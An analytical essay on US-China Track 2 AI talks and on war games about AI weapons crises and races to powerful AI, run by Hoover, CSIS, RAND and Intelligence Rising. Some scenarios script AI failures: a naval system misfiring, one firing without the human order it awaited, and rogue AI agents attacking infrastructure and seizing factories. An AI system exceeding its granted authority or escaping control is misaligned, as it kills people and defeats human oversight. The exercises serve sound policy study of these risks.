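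In the land scenario, AI-enabled weapons had unintended consequences in a conflict zone. Participants discussed whether responsibility lay with the system, its operators or those overseeing the decisions. They also tried to separate the risks that technical design standards can reduce from those that depend on operational policy, meaning the rules for using the weapon. For example, a targeting algorithm may pass every test and still be unsuitable for use in a crowded town.

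The experts agreed that the risks were urgent and that the talks should continue. They wanted confidence-building measures to be introduced in stages, starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems. They also wanted governments to exchange information about incidents in time to respond, and to deliberately slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgement. The Carnegie workshop on Taiwan had raised the possibility that leaders would instead lose time checking an AI system's output. In a single crisis, officers in the field could decide too fast while their superiors wait for someone to authenticate a recommendation.

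Most of these conclusions are general enough that the experts might have reached them without a scenario. The summary doesn't describe where Chinese and European participants disagreed about the ships or the weapons, though it mentions that they had different priorities. They may have had less to disagree about because China and the European states are not each other's main military rivals.

### A dialogue known for its glossaries

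CISS also holds Track 2 talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The talks began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. The members play games, but their publications give little sign of it. The publications are mainly glossaries and essays, such as Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* and the four-phase model of an AI crisis that Sisson built partly to draw people away from stories about particular events.

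Most of the public evidence of scenario work comes from a single webinar, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution and wrote many of the scenarios, said the group started with simple hypothetical cases meant to get people away from their prepared positions. Even the first set included AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and found that it was. Other cases dealt with disinformation and the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. At later in-person meetings, the group moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team, facing an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war.

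The two sides took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider found the differences between their scenarios revealing, because each side wrote about what it considered most dangerous. She did not say what the differences were or what any team decided to do.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who took part in the games, thought that AI supplies good information very quickly but also creates uncertainties that can lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone repeatedly stressed the need to keep a human in the loop. The public record contains little else that could be called a result, and such statements are weak evidence about behaviour. Players can favour human control in a discussion without risking anything, so a game would need to test whether they still wait for a human decision when waiting might lose them a ship.

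We know much more about the work on language, which participants in both groups of US-Chinese AI talks found necessary. Shanahan recalled that in the talks DefenseScoop described, the delegations talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both had written down their definitions. Even ordinary words could cause trouble, since the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system".

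The Brookings and Tsinghua teams responded to the same difficulty by writing parallel glossaries, one each. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the purpose is to understand precisely what the other side means. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said in the webinar that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to see how each country's technological traditions and security culture had shaped its definition, not simply to find a common one.

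Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) objects that the two sides have still not finalised a mutually agreed glossary. This is accurate, but the criticism is only partly fair because the plan was to produce parallel definitions. Still, at least one organiser hoped for more than that. Xiao said in the webinar that the joint nuclear glossary of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which took ten years, had encouraged her team to think that China and the United States could reach some consensus too.

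Governments that define a term differently can misunderstand each other in a crisis. Suppose one government calls any weapon that selects its own targets "autonomous", while another uses the word only for weapons that nobody can recall. The second government could announce in good faith that it has no autonomous drones in the area. If one of its drones then fired by itself, the first government would take that as proof that the second had lied.

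The teams also exchanged memos before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped to found the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful memos were those explaining how each side believed AI systems fail. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead has an argument for neglecting safety itself. The memos weakened that argument, at least for those who read them.

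### Fictional countries, mixed teams, role reversal and non-attribution

When a scenario uses fictional countries, participants don't have to speak for real ones. A Chinese colonel who says that Blue-Land would retaliate has not disclosed Chinese policy, and nobody can quote him as if he had. The invented names also avoid disputes about sovereignty and history on which his delegation has a fixed position. Schneider made sure her scenarios didn't reveal which country had caused the accident. Players who might be either the culprit or the victim have some reason to look for rules they could accept in either role.

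The drawback of a fictional country is that Blue-Land has no Taiwan, no treaty allies and no history of earlier incidents, all of which may decide how a real government reacts. When the participants concluded that nobody would believe in an accident, they were thinking about the United States and China again, but the fictional setting had helped them get that far. Using India and Pakistan keeps real arsenals and a real border, but China is hardly a neutral observer there, since Pakistan is its ally.

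On a mixed team, an American and a Chinese expert have to explain their reasons to each other before they can agree on a move. If the American wants to wait for more information, he may learn at once that his teammate would see the delay as preparation for an attack. In a game between national teams, he would have to infer this from the Chinese team's response, and he might never do so.

Mixing Americans and Chinese on each team is useful for finding remedies, but it works against Schelling's rule that a game needs separate groups that don't know each other's plans. Mixed teams can still misread each other, but their members will have cleared up many of the specifically American or Chinese misunderstandings before making a move. Those misunderstandings are the most important ones to expose in a game about these two countries. Organisers with enough time could let national teams play first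 and then mix them to work out what went wrong.

In role reversal, the Americans play China's leaders and the Chinese play America's, so each player has to find good reasons for conduct they would normally condemn. Bloomfield doubted that Americans could reliably think like the foreigners they were playing. In talks between rivals, this weakness is useful because the real foreigners can correct the players afterwards. If Americans playing China's leaders treat the loss of a drone as minor, and the Chinese experts say Beijing never would, both sides have learned of a line that one of them might cross without knowing it. The published accounts of these four dialogues mention role-play but do not describe a full reversal. The closest practice is in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, where the two sides take turns writing scenarios, so each has to think through a danger that the other chose.

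Non-attribution rules protect participants when they speak as themselves. At the start of each nuclear round, the organisers announced that everyone was speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote participants by name. This gave individuals some of the deniability that unofficial talks give governments. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole believes eased the pressure. But these rules don't protect participants from colleagues in their own delegation, who may report on them at home. Santoro and Gromoll write that nobody on either side imagined that they had "carte blanche".

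### The sceptics' case

Some people doubt that these exchanges are worthwhile, partly because they expect participants from China, where the state tightly controls public debate, to say only what their government has approved. The evidence from the nuclear dialogue is mixed. Chinese delegates eventually began to contradict one another, and officers of the missile force, who at first stayed away and later sat silently along the back wall, ended up presenting substantive papers. Yet at a meeting of academics in Beijing in autumn 2019, after 15 years of such contacts, the Americans still heard what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated comments". Games make it harder to rely on a script because no ministry can prepare an answer to every move, but the Chinese team in the North Korean exercise still found a way to avoid answering.

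Sceptics also suspect that the other side comes to collect intelligence. The unnamed official in DefenseScoop's report was sure that someone did so at every meeting but did not mind, because the Americans wanted to get information to Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. That is a good answer when participants have decided in advance what to convey. It is less convincing for games, which may show how former American officials weigh risks under pressure. They can't fully plan what they reveal about this, and a rival won't find it in a published strategy.

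Santoro and Gromoll concede that the United States gave away more information than it received. They argue that most of what it shared was already public, and that the Americans heard things about Chinese nuclear thinking that they could hardly have learned elsewhere. This seems plausible, but Santoro and Gromoll took part in the dialogue they were reviewing, and the Pentagon agency that funded nearly all of it also sponsored their review.

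It is also unclear whether anyone in power listens. Towards the end of the nuclear dialogue, a Chinese participant who favoured official talks admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former American official, put the sceptics' view to R. David Edelman, another former official and a member of the Brookings delegation. Edelman agreed that such groups are not the government and can never claim more access than official negotiators. He said they offer ideas about where policies might overlap, which officials are too busy to develop and governments can disown completely. He claimed only that the two countries have common interests, not that they trust each other. Hass added that progress had been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

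Participants in these unofficial talks still have ties to government. Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. It is harder to establish whether ideas from a game reach officials through these contacts. The unnamed American was briefing his old colleagues, but could only hope that his Chinese counterparts were briefing theirs. The China-Europe group's remedy is to invite officials from defence and foreign ministries as observers. Ideas would then reach decision-makers more directly, but participants may go back to their talking points if they know that their ministry is watching.

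Outsiders can't check what happened in these talks, and participants have answered this complaint less well than any other. The China-Europe summary covers four meetings in four pages, and the public record of the Brookings-Tsinghua games is a few minutes of recollection in a webinar. Meserole defends the secrecy on the grounds that it allowed trust to grow. That explains why organisers withhold names and remarks, but not why they withhold the scenarios. A group could publish a crisis between Green-Land and Blue-Land, with the injects and the options the teams considered, without exposing anyone who was there. None of the four groups appears to have done so.

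## What do players do when a crisis involves AI weapons?

Jacquelyn Schneider's war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, has published the full script of a game about an accident with an AI weapon, unlike the unofficial dialogues, which kept their scripts private. The players advise an American president on whether to let an AI system control a fleet's defences, and then on how to respond after the system kills people by mistake. Two other American studies, by CSIS and RAND, introduced AI into a crisis in different ways and reached conclusions that don't fully agree.

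### A standoff in the Taiwan Strait

Players in 2023 learned the scenario from the Hoover Institution's slides, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*. It begins in April 2026, when an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters the zone in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May, the United States announces a package of anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles for the island. Analysts expect the missiles to make an invasion much harder but warn that up to 1,000 American trainers may have to stay in Taiwan. In June, China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States sends a carrier strike group led by the USS *Ronald Reagan*.

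The Chinese coastguard orders the Americans to leave. Maritime militia, fishermen who support the Chinese navy, steer their boats dangerously close to the warships. Chinese fighters fly overhead and repeatedly lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. The militia crowd an American destroyer as it tries to return to port with a mechanical fault. When a helicopter brings more guards to the destroyer, the militia fire on it with light weapons, apparently without hitting anyone. The American commander decides not to shoot back.

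By now the crews are overworked and struggling to keep track of what is around them, and their existing defences are too slow for the number of threats. The navy has a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group, distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to make the final decision. According to the slides, letting it fire by itself would raise combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent, because it can engage targets faster.

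The commander wants permission to use the system, and only the president can give it. Each team plays a committee made up of deputies to the president's main security advisers and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The team has to make a recommendation. The president has set three priorities, in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

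This briefing favours letting the system fire by itself. The crews are exhausted, the alternative is too slow, full autonomy comes with a promised gain, and avoiding escalation ranks last. A team that still refuses is going against the organisers' framing, so a refusal in this game is more informative than an agreement.

### Who decides when to fire

The organisers then vary two details at random. Some teams hear that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in testing, and others hear 95 to 99 per cent. Neither figure indicates what kinds of mistakes the system made. Some teams hear that the whole crew has had computer-based training but only some members have practised on the system itself. Others hear that the crew is well trained and that engineers have evaluated the system under stress very similar to that of the present crisis.

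Each team recommends rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. The form has seven options, and players can tick as many as they like. Four are general orders, ranging from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The other three settle who controls the weapons:

- The AI chooses the target and fires.
- The AI chooses the target, and a person decides whether to fire.
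- A person chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

The middle setting keeps an officer in the loop, but with dozens of boats nearby, the officer may do little more than confirm the software's choice.

The president puts the system on full automatic fire regardless of what the team recommends. After three days and hundreds of incidents with Chinese boats and aircraft, an American destroyer connected to the system fires on militia vessels near the carrier group, causing significant Chinese casualties. People in China treat the dead fishermen as heroes, and Chinese social media users call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies stay silent, apparently waiting to see what the United States does.

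The players' first decision has no effect on any of this, so Hoover's game is, strictly speaking, a two-part scenario exercise rather than a war game. The organisers had good reason to design it this way. If only the bold teams had suffered a misfire, the cautious teams would have faced a different crisis, and nobody could have compared the two groups' second decisions. But the game can't show whether keeping a human in the loop would have saved the fishermen.

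For the second decision, the organisers vary China's conduct. In one version, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is right to take Taiwan. China declares the seas around the island its internal waters and begins to regulate all flights in and out. In the other, China denounces the shooting and announces live-fire exercises, but calls for calm. The militia and coastguard vessels withdraw, and American intelligence detects no new military deployments. The teams then choose among military, diplomatic, economic and covert responses.

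Hoover's organisers also wrote the injured state's response, the phase of Sisson's model that players would usually decide. Their players belong to the side whose weapon misfired, so the game offers evidence about how that side behaves after seeing the response, but not about how the injured state would decide whether to believe the shooting was an accident. That decision was the main problem in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play in Thailand.

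### What the human teams did

The published numbers of players differ because Hoover kept running the game. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 conference paper by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, reported results from 107 experts in 21 teams. The players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government. The latest version of the paper has 214 experts in 48 teams. It still mentions the first 107 players, so the larger sample evidently includes them. The study's main purpose was to compare these people with language models given the same script.

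China's posture made a statistically significant difference to what the human teams chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. In the smaller sample, Lamparth and colleagues saw a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was not significant at the 95 per cent level.

The sample is too small to show that officials would ignore how well a weapon works. Suppose the 48 teams were split evenly between the two systems, and half of those with the less accurate one chose automatic fire. The study would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if about 86 per cent of the teams with the more accurate system chose it. In the version with 21 teams, the figure would have been about 97 per cent. Either version could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

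China's posture understandably affected how players responded, since one group faced a government that was starting to close off Taiwan while the other saw the boats leave. The study doesn't show that a rival's conduct matters more than the quality of a weapon, because the two affect different decisions. Accuracy and training could influence whether players switched the system on, while posture could influence what they did after it had killed people.

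A more serious gap is that every team's crisis involved an AI misfire. No team faced the same mistake made by a human gunner, so we can't tell from the results whether leaders respond differently when a machine is to blame.

*Human vs. Machine* also compares each team's two decisions. Human teams that took aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 per cent probability of taking them again in the second, while teams that began with de-escalatory actions had a 65 per cent probability of taking aggressive ones in the second. The definition of aggressive is broad, however. In the first move, it includes leaving both targeting and firing to people. In the second, it covers 12 of the 14 options, including gathering foreign intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, so a team choosing one option at random would have about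 an 86 per cent chance of being classed as aggressive. The researchers call their classification subjective and use it only to compare groups. The gap between the two groups of teams still suggests that the response to an accident depends partly on who is making the decisions.

### The same crisis seen from Beijing

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a session held in Washington in autumn 2025. Keating, a foreign policy correspondent for the news site Vox, was on the team playing China's leaders, along with political staffers from both American parties and specialists on China. The scenario was much the same, but this time the Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system linking his ships' defences.

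The team knew that the system might save ships from an imminent attack, but also that it had never been in combat and had reached only 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, they recommended using it on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US troops. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and intelligence reports indicated that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

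Every group in the session kept a human in the loop, but the crisis still grew. The organisers had scripted the malfunction and the American reaction, so the escalation doesn't show that human control fails. In the published American version, the president overrules the players. If China's leader also overruled the players in this session, nobody tried the human control they had asked for. If he didn't, the system fired without the order it was supposed to wait for, so it was never really under their control. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, "at a minimum", that a system not exceed the authority someone has given it.

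The session gives some evidence of what players prefer. They had received assurances that the system was reliable, and Keating reports that they held to their decision however dangerous the situation became. That is better evidence than the statements in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, because these players could have lost a simulated ship by waiting for a human order. But they were Americans imagining what Chinese leaders would do, a journalist was at the table, and the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons was about to make the subject a public controversy. Real Chinese commanders might choose differently.

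A human in the loop is also only as good as the information she receives. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Keating asked what the human's role amounts to if AI supplies all the information behind the decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a similar case that had already occurred. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American armed forces indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

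An analyst's report misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the Americans came close to boarding it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had used a language model to generate the report. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required many more steps, beginning with a boarding that didn't take place. He is right, though, that people were supervising the AI all along.

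Hoover's game would not have revealed this danger, because its players choose how much control to give a weapon and can take the facts in their briefing for granted. In the real case, no weapon malfunctioned. Every officer who planned the interception could have been in the loop and still acted on a false report about the cargo, which better control over who fires would not have corrected.

### When a rival's AI is unknown

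In another study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 in which players had to decide how to deal with a rival that had AI throughout its armed forces and government. The players had no AI weapon to switch on. All 29 had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the design and results.

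The players represented Green State, which has a treaty to defend Orange State, a small country. Purple State, a rival that also has nuclear weapons, has a maritime dispute with Orange. The organisers assigned players at random to two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group received an intelligence estimate of how much AI Purple had and how this compared with Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it. Purple's moves were the same for everyone, and the organisers had decided before play that it would escalate in every round.

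The first round was a crisis without fighting. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. Each response was graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green directly, hitting satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

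In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how escalatory those responses were. Both groups tended to combine diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses more often (10 times versus 4), while those who didn't know chose more mid-level responses (23 versus 14), apparently to test what Purple could do. This pattern is weak evidence at most, because the overall difference was not significant and each player contributed three choices to the comparison.

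In the discussions, players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the area, but worried about how Purple's software would interpret them. An automated warning system might classify a step that Green took to reassure itself as preparation for an attack. CSIS suggests that the danger is modest because wars are rare, so software trained on past data would classify a deployment as probably routine. That argument is weaker if a government greatly fears missing a real attack, because it can set its warning system to raise the alarm at a low probability, however rare wars are in the data.

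In the later rounds, players also had to decide which part of Purple's military network to attack, such as its sensors, its communications or the weapons themselves. The groups' choices didn't differ significantly, but they gave different reasons. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked about slowing the crisis by disrupting the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons, since they couldn't tell what an attack on the software would achieve. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would make a bad algorithm's advice even worse, because it would be based on old information.

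The groups first diverged in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes that left room to stop. Those who didn't know favoured a stronger conventional response, hoping to end the war by escalating it. This difference was statistically significant, but the two groups gave similar ratings of the risk that their responses would lead to nuclear escalation.

CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun. That is plausible, but one significant result is weak evidence for it. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if AI knowledge had made no difference to any of them, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have had about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. The two groups also discussed the crisis in separate rooms with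 a facilitator. One persuasive advocate of a hard response could have swayed a whole room, so the 29 players provide less evidence than 29 people deciding alone.

The wording of the intelligence estimate also makes the result harder to interpret. CSIS describes the known AI capabilities as balanced between the two states. Players who lacked this information may have responded more strongly because they feared Purple was ahead, not because of uncertainty itself. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would need a group that knew Purple's AI was better.

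CSIS goes furthest beyond its evidence when it says that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The study compared a group that knew its rival's AI capabilities with one that didn't. Neither group faced a rival without AI, and CSIS itself recommends adding a group that does. Even a perfect result therefore couldn't show whether both groups were in more danger than they would have been without any AI.

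### When machines act first

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes a war game in which players used AI and autonomous systems in a conflict. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

This can happen without any malfunction. Suppose a government sets its uncrewed ships to fire at any aircraft that comes within a certain distance. Its rival sends a fighter to make a close pass, as its pilots have often done, and expects a radio warning. A ship shoots the fighter down in seconds, before anyone in either government can treat the pass as a bluff.

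RAND's players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Keating recounts a thought experiment in which Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, applied the same logic to the Cuban missile crisis. If President Kennedy could have programmed the navy's ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that ran the blockade, and had persuaded Moscow that they wouldn't wait for his order, the threat might have been more credible than his word, but he would also have been trusting the machines not to make a mistake.

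Automatic fire deters a rival only if the rival believes it is switched on. A ship on automatic fire looks just like a ship whose captain must approve each shot. A government can announce the setting, but a rival has good reason to suspect a bluff, because the announcement is easy to make and the setting is only software. If the rival doesn't believe it, the government has accepted the danger of automatic fire without gaining any deterrence. If the CSIS result holds up, the government may also face heavier attacks in a war, since players who couldn't tell how a rival used AI hit it harder once fighting began.

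RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if a rival believes that the United States will stay in the region and is still less afraid to sink a ship with nobody on board.

The researchers call their report exploratory, and a single game can't show how often machine speed would lead to escalation. The game also had no real autonomous fleet, so the result depends on how realistic the adjudication was.

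### Do the three games disagree?

AI had a different part in each game, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Game | What AI was in the game | What made the crisis worse | Main finding about players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover | The players' own defence system | A scripted misfire | They responded to China's posture, with no significant effect of accuracy or training |
| CSIS | Something the rival had, described in an intelligence estimate | Scripted attacks by the rival | They responded more strongly in the third round if the rival's AI was unknown |
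| RAND | Autonomous systems under the players' command | The speed of the systems, at least in part | They used autonomy settings to signal resolve |

CSIS presents its results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, while RAND's game seems to support that view. But in the CSIS exercises, no machine could fire before its owners had finished talking. Players could deliberate for as long as the facilitator allowed, and Purple's next attack came on schedule whatever they did. Such an exercise can't produce a war that moves too fast for people to stop, so the absence of one is no evidence against RAND's finding. We can learn little from RAND's game, however, about the ordinary early stage of a crisis, when people still have time to send diplomats.

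In these games, players paid close attention to how each side interpreted the other. Hoover's teams adjusted to signs of China's intentions, CSIS's players worried about how Purple's software would interpret their surveillance, and RAND's players tried to communicate through the settings on their weapons. The technical quality of the AI seems to have mattered less, although only Hoover tested it directly, and with too few teams to rule out a moderate effect.

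The designs explain one disagreement less well. All the groups in Keating's session kept a human in the loop as the danger grew, while RAND's players treated autonomy as something they could adjust to show resolve. Keating's players were advising a leader about a single untested system before any war had begun, whereas RAND's were already in a conflict. Perhaps people insist on human control until fighting starts and then give it up. The date may also matter, since by 2025 people working on security in Washington had heard years of argument about keeping humans in the loop. The players themselves may also have differed, which is hard to rule out with only one game and one session to compare.

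## What do exercises about a race to more powerful AI find?

In the games about AI weapons in a local crisis, an armed force used AI for a particular job. Other organisers worry more that companies and governments will race to build ever more powerful systems, and will go to war over who builds them first or lose control of them. A game about such a race needs different roles, because a company may matter more than any navy and the AI may have aims of its own. The story may run over months or years, and the organisers have to decide what AI systems that don't yet exist could do.

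Three series of exercises assign roles differently. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, everyone plays a government official, and companies and AI systems appear only in the script. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, gives companies their own teams. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, also has someone play the AI.

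### Two hours with the president's advisers

RAND's exercises imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Ten to 16 people take part, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and the facilitator ends by asking whether their first advice still looks right.

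An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups on its Infinite Potential platform. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. RAND writes both turns in advance, so these are scenario exercises and not strictly war games.

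The scenario closest to a race with China is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times for its first published report. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own system has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who expected a large advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and some suggested giving the companies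 access to classified data.

The link between belief and advice is plausible, but the exercise can't show that changing the belief would change the advice. Deep distrust of China, for example, could lead a player both to expect a decisive advantage and to favour confrontation. RAND could test this by telling randomly chosen groups different things about how long an AGI lead would last, much as CSIS varied what its players knew about a rival's AI.

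### Whom to blame for a rogue AI

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

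Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of the scenario. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In every run, the players' response in the first turn depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before Beijing could move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they quickly needed China's close cooperation to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

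The role-play in Thailand was about whether a government could prove that its weapon had fired by accident. In this exercise, the government that was attacked has to choose a culprit before anyone has offered an explanation, and no government can speak for the real culprit. Players said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so a wrong guess in the first week could start a war with the country whose help they would need a week later. Players identified some steps worth taking whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

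In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also thought cooperation with China was vital. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to arrange this cooperation.

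In a later scenario, Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The advice depended on whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and on whether it is better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help in a natural pandemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether the scenario is realistic.

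Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have also taken part in exercises that use RAND's method, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). They played cabinet members dealing with criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had backed the model, so the officials could not treat the crisis simply as an attack from abroad.

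Players in the American exercises kept asking for facts that would settle what to do, such as who had launched the attack or whether a company really had AGI. The exercises are good at exposing such gaps in knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about what a government should buy. RAND set out to learn which capabilities and plans players would want, but the players didn't have to pay for them. A player who had to choose between a team of AI analysts and backup power for hospitals might want different things. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some of these capabilities to future groups to see whether they help, which would be a much better test.

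### When companies are players too

In Intelligence Rising, each turn represents about two years, long enough for a company to overtake its rivals or for a new president to abandon an agreement. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried a first version in 2017 and developed it as a free-form role-play from 2018. A five-day workshop in 2019 produced a full set of rules, and an online version followed in 2020. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

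In the usual set-up, two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides the results. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A team with strong cyber power has a better chance of stealing a rival's research, though a dice roll can still make the theft fail.

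Research moves the teams along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New applications cause problems, such as disinformation or unemployment, which reduce global stability unless a team addresses them. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

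*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important, but put most of their effort into making AI more capable and turned to safety at the last moment. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports this as a main finding, along with governments sometimes taking military action when they felt they were falling behind.

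In "quite a few" of the games, the side in second place, usually a government and its allied company, tried to stop the leader from building radically transformative AI, often by cyberattack and sometimes by force. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a rival with such AI might be able to end their country's independence, so it was safer to strike before the rival finished building it. The facilitators say that watching these games made them considerably more worried about war. They also came to think that an agreement protecting each side's autonomy is often necessary for a good ending, because it removes part of the motive to attack.

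In the facilitators' account, China is often the country that attacks. CNAS (2026) recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That would be a useful counterpart if it also included a team to play out China's response. Without one, the exercise could easily end at the intervention and leave out what follows.

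Governments usually negotiated only when one side was about to deploy its system, and these hurried talks seldom produced terms that both could accept. When the parties signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources cheated. The best endings came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify compliance. A joint pause before the last level of technology often helped too.

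In about a third of the most recent games, China took control of Taiwan's advanced chip factories, mainly because of the competition for computing power. This slowed Western AI development and made the world less stable, but it did not stop the race.

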